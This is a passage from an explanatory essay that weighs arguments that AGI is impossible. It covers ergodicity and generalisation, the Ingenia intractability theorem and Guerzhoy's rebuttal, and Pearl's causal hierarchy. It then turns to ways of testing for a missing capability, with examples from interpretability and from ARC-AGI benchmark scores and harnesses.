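The computer scientist Aaron Sloman has a different reason for doubting that computers can match mathematical insight. He asks how slicing one corner off a solid with flat faces changes the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces. Cutting off a corner removes it and leaves a triangle, which adds three corners, three edges and a face, so the result has 10 corners, 15 edges and 7 faces. People can work this out by picturing the cut, and Sloman thinks it would be hard to get a computer to discover it that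 way. Rapaport replies that AI only has to reach the same results by some computable method. This is a good reply if X is the ability to answer such questions, but it would not satisfy someone who takes X to be the experience of picturing the cut.

### Ergodicity and the limits of past data

Landgrebe and Smith argue, without using Gödel, that nobody can obtain the mathematical model AGI would require. A computer needs such a model because it runs an algorithm, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model. The 2026 paper and the earlier book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* both say the model is unobtainable because intelligence comes from complex systems. A complex system in their sense evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, depends on context and has no fixed range of possible states. Human beings are such systems, and so are the societies and natural surroundings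 in which they act. Their central formal claim is that such systems are not ergodic.

A process is ergodic if following one history for long enough gives the same average as looking across all possible histories. For a quantity $X(t)$ that changes over time,

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T X(t)\,dt = E[X]$$

The left side averages over time in one history, and the right side averages over all histories. One die rolled 6,000 times gives about the same average as 6,000 dice rolled once. Suppose instead that half the population gets a coin with two heads, the other half gets a coin with two tails, and everyone keeps their coin for life. This process is non-ergodic because half of all tosses in the population are heads, but each person sees only heads or only tails.

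Landgrebe and Smith take their main example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The average growth factor is

$$\tfrac12(1.5)+\tfrac12(0.6)=1.05$$

which looks like a gain of 5% per round. But a player who wins as often as they lose multiplies their wealth by $1.5\times0.6=0.9$ every two rounds, and the typical growth factor per round is

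$$\sqrt{1.5\times 0.6}\approx 0.949$$

which is a loss of about 5%. If many people start with \$100 and play 100 rounds, their average wealth should be about \$13,150, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 52 cents. Only about 14% of players come out ahead. A few enormous winners pull up the average.

Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning through the theory of generalisation. Developers choose a model that makes few errors on training examples and expect it to make few errors in use. The mathematical guarantee behind this expectation assumes that training cases and later cases come from the same probability distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that a non-ergodic world violates this assumption, because deployment will always include situations that the training data do not cover. Low training error then guarantees nothing about performance in use, and they conclude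 that no machine can acquire general intelligence.

The first weak point is the inference that if a process is non-ergodic, past data don't cover its future. The process with two kinds of coin is non-ergodic, yet records from many people are a good guide to what a new person might have. The gamble is non-ergodic too, but every round has the same odds, and a few lines of algebra show how to play it well. A player who stakes only a quarter of their wealth each round multiplies it by 1.125 after a win and 0.9 after a loss, for a typical gain of about 0.6% per round. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the simple example does not carry over to real complex systems, which lack its recurring patterns. But then their argument depends on that lack of patterns, and they need evidence for it beyond the gamble.

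It is still plausible that the world keeps producing situations unlike those in any training set. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the cases a system meets are new in kind. Its overall error rate is then

$$e=(1-q)\,e_{\text{old}}+q\,e_{\text{new}}$$

If a fifth of the cases are new and the system gets 5% of familiar cases wrong, its overall error could be anywhere from 4% to 24%, depending on its error rate on new cases, $e_{\text{new}}$. The theory gives no guarantee about $e_{\text{new}}$, so it doesn't rule out a low value. To show that AGI is impossible, Landgrebe and Smith would have to prove that $e_{\text{new}}$ must be high for every machine.

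They do predict that tests with constantly renewed data will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, since almost every long conversation is a new sequence and the induction heads that Buckner describes work even on random sequences. The prediction could be true of situations that are new in some deeper way, but no one can test that without specifying how different a situation must be.

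Brains also learn from a limited past in a changing world, as Landgrebe and Smith accept. They write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this intelligence. If non-ergodicity alone made such responses impossible, people could not produce them either, so the argument needs a premise about what brains can do that programs cannot. Landgrebe and Smith attribute the difference to the fact that no mathematical model of the brain is available, since as materialists they can't attribute it to an immaterial mind.

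### Whether AGI requires a model of the brain

*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023), a review of the book, objects that building AGI doesn't require a model of the brain. Rapaport distinguishes simulating an ability, which means producing the same results by any method, from emulating a system, which means copying how it works inside. Two programs that sort the same list by different procedures simulate each other without emulating each other. The book claims that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. Rapaport replies that human abilities cover a range and that an AGI only has to get within it. He compares the book's argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

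The distinction matters for the book's claim that even an approximate model of a complex system must fail because its results "will deviate exponentially from reality". This deviation is a serious problem for predicting what a particular person will say several days from now. But a simulated storm can still behave like a storm after a few weeks, when it no longer bears any relation to the real weather. Likewise, a model of a mathematician could soon diverge from the mathematician and still prove theorems, though different ones. Two people given the same problem also diverge, and failing to predict each other doesn't make either of them less intelligent.

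The book holds machines to a higher standard than people in other ways. It requires self-driving cars to have the reliability of mathematical proof, which no human driver has. It says inadequate models of language will cause failures such as answering an urgent cry for help with a routine question or missing a pun. Rapaport points out that people under pressure also answer badly, and that many people miss puns.

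He also finds that the book uses "cannot" in two senses, to mean either that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems or that no possible mathematics could model them. Most of the book's detailed evidence concerns existing methods and supports only the first, weaker claim. Landgrebe and Smith defend the stronger claim by comparing AGI to a perpetual motion machine and by citing the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who they believe ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics. But a perpetual motion machine would break known laws of physics, while no known law forbids AGI. Even the complex-systems textbook they cite rejects the view that such systems are incomprehensible and describes them as "algorithmic".

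Landgrebe and Smith answer two theoretical arguments that AGI must be possible. One uses the universal approximation theorem. Roughly, for any continuous function $f$ on a closed and bounded region $K$, and any permitted error $\varepsilon$, there is a neural network with one hidden layer whose output $g$ satisfies

$$\sup_{x\in K}\lVert f(x)-g(x)\rVert<\varepsilon$$

An optimist might infer from the universal approximation theorem that some network can reproduce intelligent behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem doesn't show that training will ever find this network. They are right, and this is enough to defeat the optimist's proof. They also object that the theorem assumes a fixed function on a bounded region, while real situations keep changing and may not follow any stable mapping from input to output. This second objection is weaker, because a person who answers the same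 question differently on two days may be following one stable rule that takes yesterday's conversation as part of the input.

The other argument starts from the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, proposed by the physicist David Deutsch in 1985, which says that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Deutsch had a quantum computer in mind, since an ordinary one does not meet his standard for simulating quantum systems. If the principle holds and the brain is a finite physical system, a computer can simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that using it would require the equations and exact starting state of about $10^{26}$ interacting particles and their surroundings, which is more than anyone could measure.

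In this reply, Landgrebe and Smith say they do not claim that a complex system's behaviour is uncomputable once its equations and starting state are known. This is a large concession, because it leaves open that an intelligent program could exist, and their thesis becomes that people will never obtain one. But people can obtain things without being able to model them first. Evolution produced brains without equations for brains, and developers train networks to do things that nobody can program by hand. Landgrebe and Smith need to show that no search like evolution or training could find an intelligent program, and the difficulty of measuring particles in a brain doesn't show this.

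They also object that an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one possible history and would not predict an open environment. But a human life is also only one possible history, and people are intelligent without being able to predict an open environment. A simulated brain that did as well as the original would be enough for AGI.

### The Ingenia theorem

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that nobody can create human-like AI by learning from human data in any realistic amount of time. Its abstract calls the idea that minds compute a useful tool for cognitive science. Van Rooij and colleagues can therefore accept that a program for human-like behaviour exists and still hold that finding it is intractable.

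They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes of human behaviour, each a pair of a situation $s$ and what a person did in it. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program $A$, no longer than a set limit, that does slightly better than random guessing:

$$\Pr_{s\sim D}\big[A(s)\in B_s\big]\;\ge\;\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\varepsilon(n)$$

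$D$ is the distribution from which the examples come, $B$ is the set of all available behaviours, $B_s$ is the set of acceptable behaviours in situation $s$, and $n$ is the size of the situation's description. The margin $\varepsilon(n)$ by which she must beat random guessing may shrink as situations become more complicated, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of $n$. If there are 1,000 behaviours and 10 are acceptable, random guessing succeeds 1% of the time, so she needs only a little more than 1%. She also doesn't have to succeed every time she runs her learning method.

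According to the theorem, AI-by-Learning is intractable, meaning that the time it needs grows faster than any fixed power of $n$. For $n=100$, a method that takes $n^2$ steps needs 10,000 of them, while one that takes $2^n$ steps needs about $10^{30}$. At a billion steps per second, the second method would take about 40 trillion years.

The proof is a reduction, an argument that a fast solution to one problem would give a fast solution to another that is known to be hard. The hard problem is Perfect-vs-Chance. It starts with examples that each pair a string of zeros and ones with a single zero or one, and the task is to tell which of two kinds of source produced them. Either a short, fast program can predict the single digit from the string perfectly, or no short program can predict it noticeably better than a coin toss. The examples are guaranteed to fit one of these cases. If Ingenia had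 a fast learning method, she could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. A program that beat chance would show that the source was predictable, and repeated failure would indicate that it wasn't. So a fast method for AI-by-Learning would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which computer scientists have shown to be impossible if certain widely believed but unproved assumptions hold.

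Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, locates the error in the letter $D$. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, $D$ is the distribution of human situations and behaviours. In the proof, $D$ can be any distribution from which a computer can draw samples quickly. The reduction uses Ingenia's method on the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance, which need not resemble human behaviour at all. A method that learns human behaviour well might fail on them, and then the reduction doesn't work. The proof establishes the statement on the left, but the conclusion about AGI needs the one on the right:

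$$\forall L\;\exists D:\; L \text{ fails on } D \qquad\qquad \forall L:\; L \text{ fails on } D_{\text{human}}$$

Here $L$ stands for any fast learning method. It has been well known in outline since the 1980s that every method fails on some distribution, but this doesn't imply that they all fail on one particular distribution, the human one.

Guerzhoy shows that the proof is flawed by applying it to tasks computers can already do. If "situation" means a photograph in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and "behaviour" means its label, every step of the proof still holds, and the conclusion is that learning to label ImageNet is intractable. Neural networks have done this since 2012. He adds an even easier task, sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The proof would imply that learning this is intractable too, although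 a program only has to calculate an average.

Van Rooij and colleagues restrict $D$ to distributions that a computer can sample quickly, and Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij regards this as significant. The restriction is reasonable, since people also respond quickly, but it still allows distributions that have little to do with people, such as those produced by a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input and is easy to calculate but extremely hard to reverse. Human behaviour is much more orderly. Someone modelling the moves of chess players, for instance, can rule out every illegal move in advance. Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that ideal conditions make Ingenia's task easier than real engineering, so the real task must be at least as hard. But they make her task harder in one respect, by requiring a method that works for every permitted $D$.

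A defender could try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can compute hash functions and do other hard calculations with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy answers that if the data include the written steps, or a computer program for the calculation, learning may be easy. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, learning may be impossible, but no human without the key could do the task either. A defender would have to find a part of human behaviour that matters for intelligence and is unlearnable even from complete data.

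Any repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to prefer some patterns over others before it has seen any data. The networks that first succeeded on ImageNet suited images partly because they looked for the same small features all over a picture. A bias that suits one distribution will hurt on others, so no method is best for all of them. Some bias might suit human behaviour even if learning in general is intractable. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that anyone has found such a bias or ever will, and he stresses that he has not proved that learning human-like behaviour is tractable.

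In a preprint on mistakes that researchers make about AI, Van Rooij and Guest tell researchers to recognise that "AI systems cannot scale". The Ingenia theorem would support that claim for human-like AI only if someone repaired its proof. The theorem also covers only one route to such AI, learning from samples of behaviour. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where the model learns from the results of its own attempts, including attempts that no human has made.

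In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution against broader claims of intractability. A physical process on Earth produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is intractable for any physical process, then either an astronomically unlikely event happened here or the usual assumptions about hard problems are false. He thinks a believer in physical explanations should take the second possibility more seriously than most computer scientists do. A simpler conclusion is that producing intelligence was never intractable. But evolution didn't learn from a record of human behaviour, so its success is no direct evidence against the Ingenia theorem. It shows only that even a repaired version of the theorem wouldn't rule out producing intelligence in another way.

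### What observation alone cannot teach

The computer scientist Judea Pearl names a more specific missing component, the ability to reason about interventions, or what would happen if someone changed something. His view draws on the mathematics of structural causal models. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) describes these as sets of equations, with some random noise, for how each quantity gets its value from others. A single model determines both what people will observe if they leave the system alone and what will happen if they interfere with it.

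Suppose two houses each have two lights, X and Y, and a hidden device $U$ that tosses a fair coin every evening and turns light X on if the coin lands heads. In house A, light Y is wired to light X and copies it. In house B, light Y is wired to the hidden device and copies that instead. A neighbour watching from the street sees the same pattern at both houses, with both lights on half the time and both off half the time. If somebody forces light X on by hand, light Y always comes on in house A, but in house B it comes on only when the coin lands heads.

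| | Observed without interference | Y on, when X happens to be on | Y on, when somebody forces X on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **House A: Y copies X** | Both on 50%, both off 50% | 100% | 100% |
| **House B: Y copies U** | Both on 50%, both off 50% | 100% | 50% |

In Pearl's notation, the last column is $P(Y=1\mid do(X=1))$. A learner that only watches gets identical data from the two houses and must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about at least one. More evenings of watching or a larger network won't help. If the learner answers 75% as a compromise, it is wrong by 25 percentage points for both houses.

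The causal hierarchy theorem generalises this example. Pearl's hierarchy sorts questions into three levels: what people will observe, what would happen after an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. The theorem shows that, in general, answers at one level do not determine the answers at the next. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) applies it to neural networks. The limit holds even though networks can approximate any function, because many networks that fit the same observations equally well predict different effects of interventions. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) uses the theorem to argue that a representation of observed data, however good, need not contain everything required to answer causal questions.

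Like the argument about the "bag of words" program, this one is valid because the learner never receives the information it needs. But the conclusion depends on the learner having no other assumptions. If the neighbour knows that nothing hidden controls both lights and that Y cannot control X, the observations are enough to show that X controls Y. Scientists use assumptions of this kind when they can't experiment, as astronomers did in learning a great deal about what moves the planets.

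Guerzhoy summarises Pearl's argument about AI as the claim that intelligence requires reasoning about interventions and that LLMs cannot do it. The necessity premise is plausible, since planning largely means asking what would happen if one acted. The absence premise is weaker. An LLM learns passively in pre-training, because it can't choose what to read, but much of what it reads is about interventions. For example, somebody may have written, "I switched on the first light by hand and the second one stayed dark," which rules out house A. The theorem applies to a learner that sees only the lights, but an LLM can read reports by people who touched the switches.

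Reports also have limits, because they may be false, the model may misinterpret them, and none exist for experiments that nobody has done. Medical papers can teach a model what existing drugs do in patients, but it has to predict a new drug's effects from general principles, which may be wrong. Even when the text contains useful information, an LLM may not have learned to use it. Whether it has must be tested with experiments on models, because it can't be determined from the theorem.

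A system that can act can get the missing information directly. A model with a suitable harness can change one line of a program, run it and see whether the error goes away, which is an intervention in Pearl's sense. In the example, it could force light X on for ten evenings. If light Y stayed off on any of those evenings, that would rule out house A. In house B, the chance of light Y coming on all ten times is $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.1%, so ten successes would be strong evidence for house A.

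Even unlimited experiments leave some questions open, for people as much as for machines. Suppose half of patients recover with a certain drug and half recover without it. The drug might do nothing, or it might cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and stop everyone else from recovering. Every randomized trial would give the same result in both cases, 50% recovery in each group. But if a patient stayed ill without the drug, it would have helped them only in the second case. Without further assumptions, for example about how the drug works in the body, no human doctor could tell whether it would have helped that patient.

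## How the absence of a component can be tested

Judea Pearl's claim that LLMs cannot reason about interventions is fairly easy to test, because he says what the missing component does instead of only naming it. If a critic's only evidence that a model lacks planning is that it failed a planning puzzle, "it lacks planning" just restates the result. The critic also has to predict something else, such as which other tasks the model will fail, which equally hard ones it will pass, whether a bigger model will fail too, or what addition would fix the failure.

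The prediction should also be one that would probably be false if the model had the component. Suppose a model without the component fails a task 95% of the time. If the instructions are so confusing that a model with the component would fail 60% of the time, a failure multiplies the odds that the component is missing by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. If clearer instructions would reduce that 60% to 10%, a failure multiplies the odds by 9.5. Much of the work in testing for a missing component is therefore removing other reasons for failure.

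### A floor that scaling does not lower

If a task needs X and scaling can't supply X, then at some point making the system bigger should stop helping. Its error rate will approach a floor above zero. Here are two invented curves, in which $C$ stands for training compute in some convenient unit:

$$E_1(C)=0.8\,C^{-0.1}\qquad\qquad E_2(C)=0.30+0.5\,C^{-0.174}$$

The first falls towards zero, though slowly. The second can never go below 0.30.

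| Training compute $C$ | Error with no floor | Error with a floor of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 0.635 | 0.635 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.524 |
| 10,000 | 0.318 | 0.401 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.201 | 0.345 |

A short record can't establish a floor or rule one out. If the record stops at $C=100$, the curves are hard to tell apart. A tester would need about 2,600 questions just to make the gap between 0.505 and 0.524 twice the sampling error of the measured score. At $C=1{,}000{,}000$, about 40 questions would be enough, but someone would have to pay for a model with 10,000 times the compute.

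Even a real floor may have nothing to do with intelligence. If 5% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a perfect system will have a 5% error rate. If a text reports fair coin tosses, no predictor can get its loss below 0.69 per toss, however large it is. Testing people helps, because if careful people score 98%, an error floor of 30% can't be due to the answer key. But the floor applies only to the method that developers scaled. Another kind of training might remove it, so the critic has to say whether the claim covers models trained that way.

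### Failing some tasks and passing others that are as hard

A system that lacks one component should fail mainly at tasks that need that component, rather than at many things, as a weak system does. Neuropsychologists reason this way about brain damage. A patient who can't recognise faces but can still recognise tools and read small print probably doesn't just have poor eyesight.

To apply this to AI, a tester writes two sets of tasks that are as similar as possible, except that only one set requires X. Suppose people score 90% on both sets, while a model scores 88% on the tasks that don't require X and 35% on those that do. The 53-point difference needs an explanation specific to X. If the model had scored 40% and 35%, general weakness would be the more likely explanation.

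Tasks that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for an LLM. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) discusses this problem using the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between performance and competence. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success, and competence is its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Millière and Rathkopf think researchers are quick to suspect that an LLM performs well without being competent, like a student who cheats. They think researchers usually ignore the possibility that an LLM is competent but performs badly, like a well-prepared student who panics.

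The term "auxiliary factors" refers to causes of failure that aren't part of the ability under test. In a study of grammar, for example, researchers could ask a model which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or they could compare the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences. Models often did better when probabilities were compared. Answering the question requires an explicit judgement about grammar, which is a further skill beyond following the grammar.

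Unequal test conditions can make a model appear to lack an ability it has. In one experiment on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, people did better than LLMs, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher gave LLMs a few examples first, the models did as well as the people or better.

Limited computation can also make a model fail a test. Some experimental models can repeat an internal calculation as many times as the user chooses before answering. Researchers gave one of them a sentence about someone who tried to make lamps by putting glow sticks in jars but "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". With only a few repetitions, the model favoured "jars" for the gap, and with more it favoured "glow sticks". Its parameters were the same throughout, so the mistake it made with few repetitions didn't show that it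 lacked the ability to solve the problem.

It isn't always clear which factors are auxiliary. LLMs can do well on analogies between strings of letters, but their scores fell when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Two critics concluded that the models have no general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders of the models answered that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which LLMs do badly without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf lean towards the defenders but point out that people also have to keep track of positions. The defenders' explanation is acceptable by Popper's rule because it leads to a new prediction, that the model should do well again if it gets help with the counting alone.

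### A jump when the component is added

If a system fails because it lacks X, supplying X and changing nothing else should produce a large improvement. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, tried something close to this. Schema is a harness for playing games whose rules the player doesn't know. The model writes its theory of the game as a program that predicts the result of each action. The harness checks the program against everything that has happened and reports any mismatch. It can also use the program to search for a plan, and it stops the plan as soon as a prediction fails.

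The games came from ARC-AGI-3, a test that scores players from 0% to 100% by comparing the number of actions they take with the number people take. Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in its usual coding harness and 99.2% in Schema. Zeng and colleagues then removed one part of Schema at a time and tested a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the ten games that took people the most actions.

| Version of Schema | Score | Loss in points |
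|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% | – |
| Model describes the rules in prose instead of a program | 58.8% | 14.1 |
| No checking of the program against past events | 62.3% | 10.6 |
| No tools for planning | 59.2% | 13.7 |
| No interruption when a prediction fails | 52.4% | 20.5 |

Every part helped, so the gain didn't come from one missing ingredient. The interruptions helped most. In one game without them, the model assumed it could reuse a refuelling station, continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, and ran out of energy.

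Zeng and colleagues conclude that leading models have the ability to understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use it. This is a reasonable reading, because the harness contained no information about the rules of any game and the model wrote the programs. A critic could reply that the model lacked a reliable way to check its beliefs and the harness supplied one, which would also fit the scores.

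Another of their experiments counts against the critic. On 21 text games with hidden rules, GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort won 11 with a basic harness and 19 with Schema. At maximum effort, it won 19 with the basic harness and all 21 with Schema. If a model can get most of the benefit of an addition by reasoning for longer, the addition is useful, but the model has a way to replace it.

A jump in score proves little if the added component contains the answers. The nonprofit ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, released a harness that scores 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying human moves, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Less obvious help can also fail to carry over to new tasks. Researchers at Duke University designed a harness using three of the games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but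 the score stayed at 0% on yet another. ARC Prize therefore doesn't accept scores on the public games, including Schema's 99.2%, as a measure of progress towards AGI.

### A search inside the network

Behaviour alone often can't show whether a model has an ability or is getting the right answers in some other way. Interpretability researchers try to find out by examining how the network works inside.

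In a study that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network of the same basic type as an LLM to add numbers on a "clock" with 113 positions, where 0 follows 112, so that $100+50=37$. They trained it on 30% of the $113^2=12{,}769$ possible sums. The network soon got those right but failed on the rest, which means that it had memorised the answers. After much more training on the same sums, it began to get the others right too.

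The researchers examined the network's internal calculations and found that it was using trigonometry. It turned each number into an angle and added the angles with the identity

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/113$. It then gave each possible answer $c$ a score based on $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is correct, and it combined the results for several values of $w$. When the researchers removed the signals for those values, the network could no longer add. Removing the other signals did no harm.

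They also followed the mechanism through training. The network still failed on new sums after it had developed its general method, because the memorised answers interfered. It became reliable only after further training removed them. A tester who looked only at its answers before then would have concluded that it couldn't add.

Millière and Rathkopf think a mechanism should be judged by how general and flexible it is. They call the assumption that a mechanism must be inferior if it differs from the human one mechanistic chauvinism. A critic might make this mistake by saying that the network doesn't really add because no person adds by taking cosines. Judged by its generality and flexibility, the trigonometric method is a real ability to add on this clock, since it works for sums that the network had never seen. But the ability is narrow, because the network cannot take the number 114 as an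 input.

The opposite error is to accept success that has the wrong cause. Early in training, the network got every sum in its training set right from memory alone. Nobody could have distinguished this from addition without testing the network on new sums or examining its internals.

Finding a feature inside a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. Suppose researchers can tell from a model's internal signals whether a road is closed, but when they change the signal from "closed" to "open", the model suggests the same route. The model contains the information but doesn't seem to use it to choose the route. Even if the route did change, that wouldn't prove the model normally uses the signal, because an artificial change can activate a part of the network that is usually idle.

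Failing to find a feature is even weaker evidence. A large LLM may do what X does in a form that nobody has thought to look for, just as few people would have looked for addition in a set of cosines. Interpretability is therefore better at showing that X is present than at showing that it is absent.

### Chollet's definition and the first ARC-AGI puzzles

The ARC-AGI tests are the best case for seeing how these kinds of evidence work in practice, because they have run since 2019 and their designers said in advance what they thought AI lacked. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created them, argues that skill is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can buy almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Leaving out most of the details, his formula averages a ratio over many tasks:

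$$\text{intelligence}\;\sim\;\text{average of}\;\frac{\text{how far the task goes beyond what the system has met}}{\text{built-in knowledge}+\text{experience}}$$

Chen and his co-authors treat a chess master who took ten years to learn the game as the equal of one who took a year. By Chollet's definition, the faster learner is more intelligent, other things being equal. *ARC-AGI-3* accordingly defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that the ordinary notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in learning but grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. The test is therefore relevant, though a system that failed it could still be intelligent in other ways.

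An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The designers tried to make every puzzle unique and solvable using only basic ideas that nearly all people share, such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects. The first two people to try the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

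*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers scaled up LLMs by a factor of more than 10,000 between 2020 and early 2024, while the best score by any method stayed around 34%. LLMs on their own went from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduces. The error rate seems to have hit a floor, but two scores can't distinguish a floor from a very slow decline. If a 10,000-fold increase in compute lowers the error from 100% to 95%, and each further 10,000-fold increase lowers it by the same proportion, halving the original error takes about $10^{54}$ times as much compute, so in practice the decline would be no different from a floor.

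Researchers then turned to test-time adaptation, in which a system adapts to each puzzle while solving it, either by searching through possible solutions or by training briefly on the puzzle's own examples. The best scores in a 2024 competition rose to about 55%. That December, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". The preview had trained on the public puzzles and was expensive to run. The version of o3 that OpenAI later released scored 53% at medium effort, which was still ten times GPT-4o's score.

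LLMs that answer without reasoning first were still doing poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, so critics who said that pre-training alone would not be enough have been right so far. But those who said the puzzles were beyond LLMs in general were wrong, because o3 is an LLM with further training.

A high score on ARC-AGI-1 also didn't always show the ability that Chollet wanted to measure. In the first competition, in 2020, the best entry scored only 20%, but the entries together solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly by trying huge numbers of simple programs until one fitted. That method relies on computing speed and takes hardly any insight.

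ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the same format but combines several rules in one puzzle and makes blind search less useful. Chollet and colleagues tested candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public and kept only those that at least two people had solved. Between two and ten people tried each one, and about 75% of attempts succeeded. So some people can solve each puzzle, but a typical person would not solve them all.

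In May 2025 the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2 was 3.0%, which Chollet and colleagues regarded as no better than noise. By the end of the year, according to ARC Prize, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, and a system that repeatedly refined Gemini 3 Pro's answers had reached 54%. ARC Prize suspects that developers have trained models on many similar puzzles, by accident or on purpose, which would make the scores weaker evidence of learning from a few examples. But a prediction that LLMs would stay near 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 would have been wrong by the end of the year.

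### ARC-AGI-3 and the difference a harness makes

Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, its designers listed exploration, planning, memory, goal acquisition and alignment as new capabilities that AI would need to succeed at it (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The test consists of simple games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the aim. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

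Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished it. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If that number is $h$ and the AI takes $a$ actions, its score for the level is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. Taking twice as many actions as people earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more in the average. A total of about 63% could therefore come from a system that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or from one that was as efficient as people on most levels and never finished the hardest.

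When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. Four months later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, although OpenAI says it had solved a longstanding mathematical problem, the cycle double cover conjecture. A model that can do research mathematics but can't play simple puzzle games looks like a clear case of a missing component.

OpenAI found that much of the cause was in the harness. After every move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so Sol had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some short notes. When the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI ran the public games again with the reasoning kept and with compaction, which summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to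 38.3%. OpenAI, which has an interest in the result, estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the same games. That average is far below 100% because the baseline leaves out people who gave up.

ARC Prize now reports scores for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and uses compaction. In September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. These two scores came from different reasoning-effort settings, so the table compares results at maximum effort.

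| Model at maximum effort | Private reasoning discarded between moves | Private reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, but the semi-private games, which ARC Prize keeps unpublished, are harder, so the table if anything understates Astra's lead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to Sol's 7.8% without it. Comparing each model with itself avoids that mistake, and both models improved greatly when they could keep their reasoning.

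Astra's parameters were the same in both harnesses, so the 36-point difference can't be due to something missing from the network. The Provider Adapter gave Astra back its own earlier work and contained no strategies for the games. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, compared with 35.2% in the Standard harness. Keeping track of what had happened seems to have mattered more than thinking longer before each move.

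The harness was not enough by itself either, since Sol did much worse than Astra with the same two kinds of help. The ability to learn these games therefore depends on both a capable network and a way of preserving its work. The network alone does lack memory from one move to the next, but this has little bearing on what an AI product can do, because developers normally supply the memory.

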